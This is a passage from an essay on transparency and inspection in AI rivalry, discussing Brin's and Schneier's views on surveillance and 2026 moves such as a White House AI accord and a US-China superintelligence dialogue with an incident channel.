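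Openness calms a rivalry when neither side wants to attack but each fears that the other does. It works best if both sides reveal about the same amount and each could respond to the other's cheating before falling too far behind. But it can endanger a side that depends on concealment. A country with only ten mobile missile launchers can't safely let a stronger rival track them. In AI, a laboratory with fewer chips but a better training method would lose its main advantage if inspectors learned the method, whereas a laboratory with more chips could reveal how many it had without giving them up. So both may support inspection in principle but disagree about what inspectors should see.

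### Watching the watchers

The physicist and novelist David Brin made a more radical proposal in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anyone can watch any street, as well as the inside of police headquarters. Brin thought the cameras were coming whether or not people wanted them, and that what mattered was who could look through them. Nearly everything is visible in the second city, but nobody has a monopoly on information because the public can also watch the police.

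The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't give people equal power. A police officer who learns your name can look you up and arrest you, but you can't do much with his. Citizens can act on what they see only if courts, elections or newspapers give them a way to. A teenager's 2020 phone video of George Floyd's death helped convict the police officer who killed him, because prosecutors and a jury were free to use it.

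AI adds a difficulty that Brin could largely ignore in 1998. In his second city, anyone may watch a million cameras, but only someone with a lot of computing power can watch them all at once and understand what they show, so citizens would need access to good models as well as to the pictures. His proposal also works poorly between states, since a government that opened its secret files to its citizens would open them to its rivals. He is more persuasive about institutions within a country. Auditors, judges and legislators can watch an intelligence service or an AI company on everyone's behalf without publishing all they see.

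### The moves of autumn 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast they advance, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted democracies to get ahead, was now asking the leading companies to control their pace. Evaluators inside a company could learn about a dangerous model months before its release, though what they could tell outsiders would depend on the terms of their access.

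President Trump was unconvinced. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to Aschenbrenner's second premise. But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's office oversees the agencies that would have to detect a rival's secret project. Putting one official in charge of both the force and those agencies could help the government act quickly, but it also concentrates more knowledge and power in one place.

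Trump had also reached an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue is to cover the technology's benefits and risks, and the two governments will set up a channel for reporting incidents, Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

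The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more details on 10 November, before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping the technology under human control. He described the incident channel as a direct way to alert each other, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. But he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

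The incident channel could be useful in the kind of crisis that deterrence by sabotage might cause. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could say so before Beijing treated it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It let their leaders communicate faster, but both countries kept building missiles. Like the hotline, the new channel carries only what each government chooses to say. None of the announced measures lets either country inspect the other's data centres, and an auditor who reports to an American company's board can't reassure Beijing about what that company is building.
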